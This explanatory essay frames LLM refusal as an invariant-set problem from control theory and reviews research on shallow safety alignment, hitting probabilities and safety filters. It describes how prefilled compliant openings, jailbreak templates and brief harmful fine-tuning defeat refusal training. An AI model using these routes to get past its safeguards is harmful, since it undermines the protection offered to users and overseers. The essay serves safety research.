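# Refusal behavior as an invariant set over token-by-token generation

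## How does a model write a response, and what is a safe set in control theory?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat assistants on these networks and train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. The model writes its answer in small steps, each of which depends on everything before it, so a refusal has to hold from one step to the next. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, has long studied a similar problem, which is to find the conditions from which an operator can keep a car or an aircraft out of trouble indefinitely. Engineers describe these conditions as a set of safe states that the system, once inside, never leaves.

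In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) connect language models and control theory by arguing that the safety of generative AI is a problem of sequential decisions. Following their argument requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### Writing one token at a time

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". A model's vocabulary typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given any text, the model computes the probability that each of these tokens comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 95%, with the remaining 5% spread over "a", "located" and all the other tokens.

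The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end or the response reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and all the tokens before it.

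To get from the text to the probabilities, the model computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. Each layer of the network computes one list for every token, using the lists that the layer below produced for that token and the ones before it. The last layer's list at the last position gives the next-token probabilities. Researchers study hidden states because they can contain information that the text does not yet show, such as whether a request resembles the harmful ones in training.

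The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same while it writes. The software usually stores hidden states to save time, but it could recompute them from the text. So for a given model and sampling settings, the text so far determines the probabilities of what comes next. The calculation doesn't distinguish tokens in the response that the model produced from tokens that someone else inserted.

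### Where refusals come from

A network that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict large amounts of existing text, has no particular tendency to refuse. Given a question about making a bomb, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as if it were completing a web page.

Developers change how a model responds mostly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example conversations, including harmful requests followed by refusals, and adjust the weights so that each token of the example response becomes more probable given the tokens before it. In preference training, they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and judgments of which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these judgments to train a second network that scores responses, then shifts the model toward responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization trains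 the model directly on the pairs, without a second network. If the people or models judging the responses prefer refusals over harmful answers, refusals become more likely. Pandya and colleagues observe that this work has mostly dealt with single turns of conversation.

Ordinary training shifts the probabilities of tokens but sets none of them to exactly zero. If openings that lead to a refusal have a combined probability of 99%, about one sampled response in a hundred starts some other way.

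Developers also try to keep preference training from dragging the model too far from where it began, because a model that chases the score alone tends to drift into odd text that happens to score well. The usual brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose the trained model opens its reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the original model opens with each 50% of the time. The divergence of the trained model from the original is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the order matters. For whole responses, the divergence is the sum of the expected contributions from each token position, which lets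 researchers measure how far into a response safety training has an effect.

### Jailbreaks and prefilling

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. For example, if a model refuses to write a phishing email, the user might instead ask for a scene in a novel where a character reads one aloud in full.

To compare jailbreaks, researchers run each one on a fixed list of harmful requests and report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that produced a harmful response. The rate depends on the judge, which is the person, rule or classifier that decides which responses count as harmful. For the same responses, the rate can be quite different under a lenient judge than under a strict one.

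Prefilling means supplying the opening of the model's response, which the model then continues. For example, a programmer who wants machine-readable data can supply an opening brace, and the model will usually continue with the data and leave out the introduction. Some companies have offered prefilling in their programming interfaces, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer can do it without permission. An attacker can ask for bomb instructions without disguising the request, start the response with "Sure, here are the steps", and let the model continue from there.

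### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight toward a wall. Its *state* is what one must know about the present to work out what can happen next, here its distance from the wall and its speed. Distance alone is not enough, because a parked car and a speeding one can be equally far away. The *action* is how hard the driver brakes, up to a limit of 5 m/s². A *disturbance* is an influence the driver does not choose, such as a wet patch of road. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The *failure set* contains the states that count as failure, here those in which the car is at the wall and still moving.

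A car moving at v m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. If the car is moving at that speed 30 m from a wall, its state is outside the failure set because it has not crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles by the bottom. Once the arm has pulled the bag up too fast, the Skittles will spill whatever the arm does next, even though none has reached the table yet. A detector that recognizes only spilled Skittles would be too late to prevent the spill.

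The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which at least one choice of future actions avoids failure forever. For the car, these are the states with at least v²/10 metres of road left. A *forward invariant set* is one that the system never leaves once it is inside, so whether the kernel is forward invariant depends on how the driver brakes. A driver who brakes fully keeps the car inside the kernel. A driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, and with only 50 m of road left will hit the wall at about 12 m/s, even though full braking would have stopped the car in time. Being in the viability kernel means that some actions would avoid failure, but the driver may not take them, and much of the difficulty with language models comes from this same problem.

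Disturbances shrink the safe set further. If a wet road can reduce braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, so a driver 45 m away is safe only if the road is dry.

### Nagumo's condition and viability theory

The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that you can determine whether a set is forward invariant by looking only at the velocities. This avoids following every path that starts in the set, which is infeasible for most systems. He published the result in *Über die Lage der Integralkurven gewöhnlicher Differentialgleichungen* (Nagumo, 1942), a paper on where the solution curves of differential equations lie. Aubin (1999) writes in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* that other mathematicians apparently forgot the theorem and rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years.

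Aubin's lecture notes consider a system that moves by x′ = f(x), with f continuous, and a closed set K of states. They state that from every point of K some solution stays in K, at least for a while, if and only if f(x) belongs to the tangent cone of K at every x in K. If f also grows no faster than linearly, the solution stays in K for all time. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) describes the tangent cone roughly as the directions that point into the set or run along its edge. Every direction qualifies in the interior, so only the boundary needs checking.

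The boundary of the car's safe set consists of the states where the distance left equals the stopping distance under full braking, v²/10 metres. At 20 m/s with 40 metres left, the distance left shrinks by 20 metres per second. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so the state stays on the boundary, which is part of the set. With braking of only 3 m/s², the stopping distance shrinks by 12 metres per second, and the state leaves the set immediately.

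Aubin calls a set *viable* if at least one solution from each starting point in the set stays inside, and *invariant* if all of them do. When each starting point has only one possible future, the two properties coincide for closed sets, which is why some authors state Nagumo's theorem as a theorem about invariance. The properties can differ when the system has a choice of actions.

Viability theory studies systems that can move in more than one way from the same state. In *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, Aubin and Cellina (1982) replaced the single velocity f(x) with a set F(x) of possible velocities at x. In a controlled system, each available action gives one of these velocities. Under some technical conditions on F, a path that stays in K exists from every point of K exactly when at least one possible velocity at each point lies in the tangent cone. Their motivation came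 largely from economics and biology. An evolving species, for example, only has to stay within the limits that keep it alive, and it does so without a planner, a forecast of its future, or anything to optimize.

*A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) explains that inside the permitted region, any control will do for the moment, and the system can carry on as before. A crisis occurs when the velocity at the boundary points outward. It can be resolved by finding another control that turns the path back or by enlarging the region. For the car, that means braking or moving the wall. If both remedies fail, the path "dies". Aubin adds that a state becomes more robust the further it lies from the boundary.

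The set one would like to stay in is usually not viable. For example, a car touching a wall at speed is still in the set of states where it has not yet gone through the wall, but it cannot remain there. The viability kernel is the largest viable part of such a set, and Aubin proves that a system that starts anywhere else in the set leaves it in finite time.

Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990), in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, give a procedure for computing the kernel, which control engineers call the maximal controlled invariant set. The procedure finds boundary points where every possible velocity points outward, removes each one along with a small ball around it, and repeats on the new boundary. Removing only the points often changes nothing, because taking the closure of the remaining set restores them. They prove that the shrinking sets converge to the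 kernel, provided that F varies smoothly enough and the speeds are bounded. They work in a space with finitely many continuous dimensions.

All of this describes motion in continuous time. A system that changes in discrete steps, such as a text gaining one token at a time, has no velocity to check and can cross a boundary without landing on it. For such a system, a set is forward invariant if every possible next state from any state in the set is also in the set.

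### Working backward from the crash

One can also start from the failure set and run the motion in reverse. This gives the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which the system will enter the failure set within a given time. For example, a car that reaches the wall at 10 m/s under full braking was 30 m away and moving at 20 m/s two seconds earlier.

For a car at 20 m/s with its brakes fully on, the one-second tube reaches 17.5 m from the wall, the two-second tube 30 m, and the three-second tube 37.5 m. The four-second tube reaches the 40 m limit, and longer tubes extend no further. A warning system that predicts only one second ahead would therefore not warn about the car at 30 m, even though the crash is certain. Gentler braking makes the tube larger.

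A *safety filter* uses this knowledge while the system runs. Pandya and colleagues describe three components: a fallback policy, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a rule for stepping in. In the car, the fallback is full braking. Suppose the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the driver, at 20 m/s, wants to coast. From 45 m, coasting until the next check would leave the car at 43 m, more than the 40 m it needs to stop, so the filter allows it. From 41 m, coasting would leave the car at 39 m, so the filter brakes instead and the car stops with a metre to spare. The filter steps in only when the next action would make it too late for full braking to prevent a crash, which is why Pandya and colleagues call this kind of filter the least restrictive.

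Such a filter needs an accurate model of the system. If the monitor's 40 m figure is calculated for a dry road, it is wrong when the road is wet. Nakamura and colleagues, whose filter relies on a learned model of the robot's surroundings, acknowledge that even a perfectly computed filter would give assurance only relative to the data used to train that model. The filter also needs a working fallback, and doing nothing is not always one. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an AI agent driving a car toward an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to steer can itself cause a crash.

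## What exactly would have to stay invariant when a model refuses?

To carry the idea of an invariant set over from the car to a language model, one has to decide what the state, the action and the disturbance are. The usual choice of state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the response tokens written so far. If s(t) is the prefix at step t and y(t) is the next token, the system moves by the rule

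s(t+1) = (s(t), y(t)),

where the brackets mean that the new token joins the end of the text. *From r to Q* (2024), a paper on preference training, uses this rule and takes the vocabulary as the set of actions. The rule itself involves no chance, because a prefix and a token together fix the next prefix. Chance comes in with the policy, which here is the model and its sampling settings.

Once the policy is fixed, the prefixes form a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) analyses generation in this form. The state has to be the whole text so far. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that has reached "brown", where that word alone contains too little of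 the history to predict that "fox" comes next.

For refusals, it makes sense to count as disturbances the tokens that come from outside the model, such as a prefilled opening, the user's next message or a web page that an agent reads, because training can change only the tokens that the model samples. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) instead treats the randomness of sampling as the disturbance, then removes it by assuming that the software always takes the most likely token. Its controller adds a small vector to the model's hidden state rather than picking tokens.

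### Prefix, cache or single vector

The prefix is an exact state, but it is awkward for control theory, which works best with states that have distances and slopes. Inserting the word "not" changes a text by one token and can reverse its meaning. Researchers therefore tend to work with numbers that the network computes from the text.

One candidate for the state is the key-value cache. For every token and every layer, it stores two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, so that the network can use them when processing later tokens without recomputing them. Karnik and Bansal note that the cache is also an exact state, but it grows with every token, which makes it impractical for their analysis. They replace it with one fixed-length vector, the hidden state of the latest token at layer 20. *BarrierSteer* (2026) also uses one hidden vector per prefix and describes sampling as a random step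 from one vector to the next.

In principle, the vector at the last token identifies the whole prefix. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard transformer with smooth components and random starting weights, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, in which no two prompts had the same vector.

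The proof treats the numbers as exact, and Nikolaou and colleagues list quantization, which rounds them, among the ways to break the result. With rounded numbers, some texts must share a vector once the texts are long enough. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits to specify, so a text of 4,000 tokens takes 68,000 bits, and there are more possible texts of that length (most of them gibberish) than possible vectors.

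The more practical problem is that the information is hard to extract. The network uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens to compute the next vector, so someone who had only the last vector would first have to recover the text from it. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of doing that to future work, since their own recovery algorithm needs the vectors at every position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also starts from the vectors at all positions, likewise notes that only one text can be correct but that computing it is difficult. A small network that predicts harm from one vector may therefore confuse two prefixes with very different futures, even if their vectors differ slightly. A claim that a set of such vectors is invariant applies to an approximate model of the system, and concluding much about the text from it requires separate evidence.

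### Three safe sets for text

Let F be the failure set, here the prefixes that the judge labels harmful. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) defines three versions of invariance, each of which has a counterpart for text. The first applies to a system that runs by itself, the second requires that some available control keep the state inside the invariant set, and the third requires the control to do so despite disturbances.

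For text, the viability kernel contains the prefixes with at least one continuation that never enters F, however unlikely the model is to generate it.

The closed-loop safe set does depend on the model. ("Closed loop" is the engineers' term for a system running with its own controller switched on.) Write h(s) for the hitting probability, the chance that generation from prefix s ever enters F. The closed-loop safe set at level ε is then

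{ s : h(s) ≤ ε },

so that ε = 0.01 gives the prefixes from which the model stays safe at least 99% of the time. The nearest match in the control literature is *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024), which looks for upper and lower bounds on the probability that a given random system stays in a safe set for all time. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, define something in between, a stochastic viability kernel, which contains the states from which the best available policy stays safe with at least a chosen probability. The closed-loop set takes the policy that the model actually has.

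The robust safe set adds an adversary who can make any insertion from a list W. A prefix belongs to the set if the hitting probability stays at or below ε whichever insertion the adversary picks. W must be limited, because an adversary who could insert anything would write the harmful text, and the robust set would be empty. If W includes inserting nothing, every prefix in the robust set is also in the closed-loop set. Every prefix in the closed-loop set is viable when ε is below 1, because a nonzero chance of staying safe means at least one safe path exists.

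The form of the limit also affects the calculation. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) computes a robust kernel by working backward from the last step. This works because the possible disturbances at each step don't depend on earlier disturbances. An attacker limited to twenty tokens over a whole conversation breaks this condition, since using tokens early leaves fewer for later. Including the number of tokens left in the state restores the condition.

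### An invented example with four states

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99 and begins to comply, with an opening such as "Sure, here are the steps", with probability 0.01. After that opening, the response becomes harmful with probability 0.9 and turns back to a refusal with probability 0.1. A refusal always ends safely.

The hitting probability is 1 for a harmful prefix and 0 for a response that has ended safely. For everything else it is the average over the next tokens:

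h(s) = Σ p(y | s) · h(s, y)

Working backward gives h = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9 at the opening and h = 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · 0.9 = 0.009 at the start.

In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) write the same calculation for all states at once as h = (I − Q)⁻¹ q. The matrix Q contains the probabilities of moving between states that are not yet harmful but could become so, and q contains the probability of turning harmful in one step from each of them. In the example, Q has a single non-zero entry, the 0.01 from the start to the opening, and q is (0, 0.9), which again gives h = (0.009, 0.9). They also assume, as in the example, that nothing harmful ever follows a refusal, and they give a theorem about how training could make this true.

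Now let an adversary have the single option of inserting the compliant opening at the start. The three safe sets come apart:

| State | Chance of harm | Viable | In the closed-loop set at 99% | In the robust set at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.009 | yes | yes | no |
| Compliant opening | 0.9 | yes | no | no |
| Refusal | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Harm | 1 | no | no | no |

The start and the opening are both viable because the model has a safe action at each, which is to refuse. It refuses 99% of the time at the start and 10% of the time after the opening. Someone who tests the model only from the start will see a harmful response about once in 111 tries and learn little about what happens after the opening.

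The example groups a huge number of different prefixes under "compliant opening" and assumes that they all have the same chance of leading to each later outcome. This is an important simplification, because in a real model those chances probably differ between "Sure, here are the steps" and "Sure, but first tell me why".

Kapoor and colleagues estimate such probabilities for real models. An exact calculation would require following every possible response, so they build a small tree that keeps at most the two most likely tokens at each step and stops after eight tokens. A judge then labels the ends of the branches. They tested four open models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. When they always took the most likely token, none of the models gave a harmful answer. But the probability of harm in the tree ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B,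 and was 0.004 for both Qwen models.

They then let an attacker choose among 18 jailbreak templates, a concrete version of W, and took the highest probability that any template produced. That probability rose to 0.144 for Llama, 0.782 for Mistral, and about 0.91 for the Qwen models. The Qwen models were much safer than Mistral without an attacker but somewhat less safe under attack, so a model's closed-loop ranking doesn't determine its robust ranking.

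Eight tokens is very short, so the judge is mostly rating openings. Anything outside the tree counts as unknown. The scores did correlate with results from a separate test, though. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 responses for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and had a different classifier label them. The rank correlation between the tree's probability and the observed share of harmful responses ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models.

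### If the model can always stop, almost everything is viable

In the decision process that *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes, every token in the vocabulary is an available action at every state, and one of those tokens ends the response. If the end token follows a prefix that is not yet harmful, the finished response contains nothing harmful. So if stopping is always possible and never harmful in itself, every prefix outside F is viable, and the viability kernel is everything that isn't harmful yet. Text has no equivalent of the momentum that can make a car's crash unavoidable before it hits the wall.

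A set's kernel can be found by shrinking the set in stages. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies viability theory to managing ecosystems, gives a version for discrete steps that keeps the states that can stay acceptable for one step, then two, and so on. For text, this procedure removes nothing, so the kernel is the whole set.

This makes the kernel much less interesting. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, treats an action as dangerous when it takes the system from a viable state to one where failure is unavoidable. The car can reach that point seconds before it crashes. In text, the dangerous action is the token that completes the harmful passage. A safety filter built on the kernel would let the model write "Sure, here are the steps" and the harmless preliminaries, then stop it one token before the text became harmful. Such a filter is an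 ordinary output classifier run at every token. It has to identify exactly which token would make the text harmful, but it doesn't have to forecast what would come after.

We want to forecast what the model will do, which is the closed-loop question. Karnik and Bansal address this question in practice. They formally define the unsafe region as the set of states from which no control avoids failure, but they compute their score for the model running without intervention.

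In the invented chain, harm is still avoidable after a compliant opening, because the kernel allows a refusal at the next step. If real models rarely refuse at that point, the reason is their transition probabilities, which training can change.

### When stopping is unavailable or makes things worse

The argument assumed that whoever controls the text can choose any token. A controller that can only nudge the model may not be able to force a refusal. Karnik and Bansal limit their added vector to a fixed length, and nothing guarantees that a vector of that length can make the end marker likely. Measured limits on control can be severe. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a controller tried to set how formally the model Gemma3-4B wrote, using only turn-by-turn corrections. After five turns, the controller could reach barely half the range of formality.

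*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) argues for a much broader theoretical conclusion, that someone who chooses the prompts can steer a well-trained model to any meaning with near certainty. It points out that an adversary could do this too. The two results don't really conflict, because this one is about an idealized model and the other is about a particular model, task and form of feedback. But together they show that whether a model can always be steered back depends on who is steering it and what they steer it with.

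Agents are a larger exception, because their text has effects that more text can't undo. Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes in the world, such as a shopping assistant letting the user's bank balance fall below the monthly cost of living. Suppose the assistant has bought a non-refundable flight, and Friday's rent will take the balance below that limit. On Wednesday the balance is still above it, but no message the assistant can write will prevent the shortfall. As with the car 30 metres from the wall, failure hasn't happened yet but can no longer be avoided, so the kernel is again smaller than the set of safe states. The state has to include the bank account as well as the prefix.

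In other cases, stopping causes the harm. The car whose AI driver refuses to steer was one example, but this can also happen in ordinary text. For example, someone might ask whether they can come off a medicine that patients have to reduce gradually. A response that ends after "Yes, you can stop taking it", before giving the schedule for lowering the dose, is worse than either a full answer or a refusal, though the same words are harmless as the first line of a longer answer. A judge therefore has to rate a text that will continue separately from the same text as a finished response, and some prefixes will be viable only if the model continues.

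### Why sampling rules out strict invariance

Strict forward invariance requires every possible next state to stay in the set. The last step of a language model, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities and gives every token a probability above zero. If the software samples from these probabilities without excluding any tokens, any text that fits within the length limit could appear, including harmful text. So an invariant set that contains an unfinished response with enough room left for something harmful must also contain harmful continuations, which makes it useless as a safe set.

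Doyen and De Lara point out that if the scenarios can be listed one by one and each has a positive probability, being safe with probability 1 is the same as being safe in every scenario. For a sampled response, requiring safety with probability 1 would therefore mean requiring safety even if an opponent picked every token. This is why the closed-loop set needs an ε above zero.

Finished responses are the exception, since they no longer change. A theorem in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) suggests that lasting safety depends on them. It applies to systems that move continuously in space, inside a bounded safe region, with noise that can take any value in a known range. Such a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting point if and only if the region contains a set that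 no noise can push it out of. The theorem doesn't cover text, but the analogy is close. Completed harmless responses form a set that nothing can push the model out of, and the model stays safe forever by reaching that set before doing harm.

Software can also set some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero, by always taking the most likely token or by discarding all but the top few. Strict invariance then becomes possible, but only if every harmful path contains a token excluded in this way.

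None of this establishes how large the probabilities are, and they vary enormously. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 responses to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. They add that a risk of one in a million per request still means an average of one harmful response a day for a service that handles a million such requests daily.

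At the other extreme, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the harmful responses found by its search had a total probability of about 4 in 10³⁴. The true probability may be much higher, since the search covers only part of the tree. If it were that small, it would still break strict invariance but would have no practical effect.

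Small risks add up when they recur at every token. If a safe response has a 0.001 probability of turning harmful at each token, the chance that it is still safe after 1,000 tokens is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of staying safe over 2,000 tokens, the risk per token can be no more than about 0.000005. Doyen and De Lara show the same effect in a small system that has to stay within three positions. At each step, there is a 1% chance of a random push in each direction. Even under the best possible control, the system has only about a 67% chance of staying there for 40 steps.

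The risk probably doesn't stay constant during a refusal, however. The overall risk is roughly the sum of the risks at each token. If the risk starts at 0.001 and halves with every token, the sum is 0.002, and the response stays safe about 99.8% of the time, regardless of its length. Long responses are dangerous only if the risk doesn't fade or if it rises again later.

### Does a harmful prefix stay harmful?

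So far, entering F has counted as final. Nazeri and colleagues state this assumption explicitly: once a response is harmful, it remains so whatever tokens follow. They take it from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, where a robot that has hit an obstacle has failed regardless of where it drives next. The assumption lets them stop their search at a harmful partial response and count the probability of every possible continuation as harmful.

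The assumption that a harmful response stays harmful as it continues fits some harms better than others. Working instructions for a weapon still work when a disclaimer follows them. "Vaccines cause autism" is misinformation if the response ends there, but not if the next sentence is "This claim rests on a fraudulent study". A sample scam email may be part of a lesson on spotting scams. In cases like these last two, a sensible judge's verdict will change as the text continues.

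A list of forbidden words avoids the problem, because a word stays in the text once it is written. Nazeri and colleagues use such lists in several of their experiments. However, these lists define harm crudely. In an experiment on breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the list includes "Scapy", the name of a general networking tool with many innocent uses.

The assumption also becomes true by definition if a response counts as a failure whenever any of its prefixes was harmful. Each prefix contains all the shorter ones, so this requires no extra memory. But it changes the quantity being measured. The chance that a response is harmful at some point is at least as high as the chance that it is harmful at the end, and the difference is the chance that it becomes harmful and then recovers. Karnik and Bansal use both versions. One of their two training methods targets the worst moment of a response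 and the other targets the finished text, but their tests score only the finished text. A response that was offensive halfway through but harmless by the end would fail under the first method and pass the tests.

The right version depends on when the reader sees the text. The worst moment during generation matters if the reader sees each word as it appears, while the finished text matters if software holds the response back until it is complete.

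### Harm that the prefix does not contain

The prefix contains everything that determines the model's next token, but not everything that determines whether the text does harm. A nurse and someone in despair may type the same question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller. The answer is routine information for the nurse and dangerous for the other person, but the judge receives identical prefixes. Pandya and colleagues handle this by distinguishing the true state of the world, which can include a user's tolerance for risk, from the text that the model observes. The failure set is then a set of world states, and the model can only estimate where the current state lies relative to it.

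Harm can also build up over several answers. A person might ask about a chemical, then a reaction, then a piece of equipment, and receive three answers that are each harmless alone. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that today's moderation classifiers are rough approximations of safe sets and have no means of keeping a conversation inside one from turn to turn. Part of the remedy is to treat the whole conversation, including earlier answers, as the prefix the judge reads. The third answer can then be the one that enters F, and the model can still refuse to give it, so the earlier argument about viability still holds.

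It stops working when the person opens a new chat for each question. Each chat starts from a prefix that contains nothing from the others, so all three can stay inside the safe set while the person collects what they need.

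## Why does refusal training act mainly on the first few tokens?

In the invented chain above, the model refuses 99% of the time at the start of a response but only 10% of the time after a compliant opening. Safety training could in principle raise both figures, but it seems to change the model's behavior mainly in the first few response tokens, just enough to produce a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and called the pattern shallow safety alignment.

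### The 2024 measurements

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had only been pretrained. They used harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 instructions, and had GPT-4 judge the responses. The chat models refused in very few ways. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

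They then supplied such openings to the base models and let them continue. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

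A model with no safety training looks nearly as safe as a safety-trained one when its response starts with the most effective refusal phrase. This is probably because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to help, and the model learns this pattern from their text during pretraining. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it only to begin with a refusal.

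To test whether refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. At each token, they gave the answer so far to both the chat model and its base model and computed the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

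In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues warn that the KL divergence doesn't show whether the difference makes the model safer. They also describe an extreme case of the shortcut, in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero and all the later tokens, given the first, a probability of one. The probability of the whole answer is zero, so the model looks perfectly safe until someone supplies the first token.

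Fine-tuning that removes refusal also acts mainly on the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, were largest for those tokens. Six updates raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a separate experiment, they penalized changes to the model's predictions much more heavily for the first five tokens than for later tokens. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples with this penalty, the model gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without it.

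### Do later models show the same profile?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured the divergence for Llama-3.1-8B and found that it fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 later. The later value is still substantial, since the earlier "Sorry" example gave only 0.37.

*A2D* (2025) reports a similar decline in two diffusion language models, LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, which can generate the tokens of a response in any order. The divergence was high in the earliest steps and soon faded, whatever the order. In these models, at least, the effect follows the order in which tokens are generated rather than their position in the response.

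Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found an early peak without any training. They gave one copy of Qwen3-0.6B an extra instruction to be safe and compared its predictions with those of an ordinary copy, following the ordinary copy's responses to 500 harmful requests. The difference spiked in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was large at words such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks. Both copies had the same weights, so the way training distributes its updates can't explain this peak. Part of the pattern probably comes from the text itself, because refusing and complying differ most at the start of a response. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) similarly found that the tokens about which a model was most uncertain clustered early in responses to HEx-PHI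 requests but were spread more evenly over answers to ordinary ones.

If refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens because that is where the model decides whether to refuse, then moving the decision later should also move the peak in the training's effect. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to assess what the user wants, then write "COMPLY" or "REFUSE" before replying. The trained model's divergence from the untrained model, given the same instructions, was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Even before training, forcing the model to write "REFUSE" produced a safe reply in every case.

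*SAVeR²* (2026) describes an exception, a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers) trained with rewards for safe behavior that software can check. Its divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on a safety dataset, but stayed low on general questions. So the shallow profile isn't inevitable, though we can't tell from the divergence whether this model would also return to a refusal after a harmful opening.

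### Expected harm as a martingale

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose a judge gives every complete response a harm score between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes

λ · (expected harm) + KL(model‖base model),

where λ sets how much weight harm gets relative to staying close to the base model.

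Let h(t) be the expected final score given the first t tokens, with the model writing the rest. In the invented chain, h(t) is the hitting probability, which starts at 0.009 and then becomes 0.9 if the model opens with compliance or 0 if it refuses. The 0.009 is the average of the two later values, weighted by how likely each is. h(t) is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

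Each token thus changes the expected harm by some amount Δ(t), which averages zero. Young calls the average of Δ(t)² the harm information at position t, or I(t), and shows that these values add up to the total variance of the harm score. In the chain, the first step contributes about 0.0080, or 90% of the variance, and the second contributes about 0.0009.

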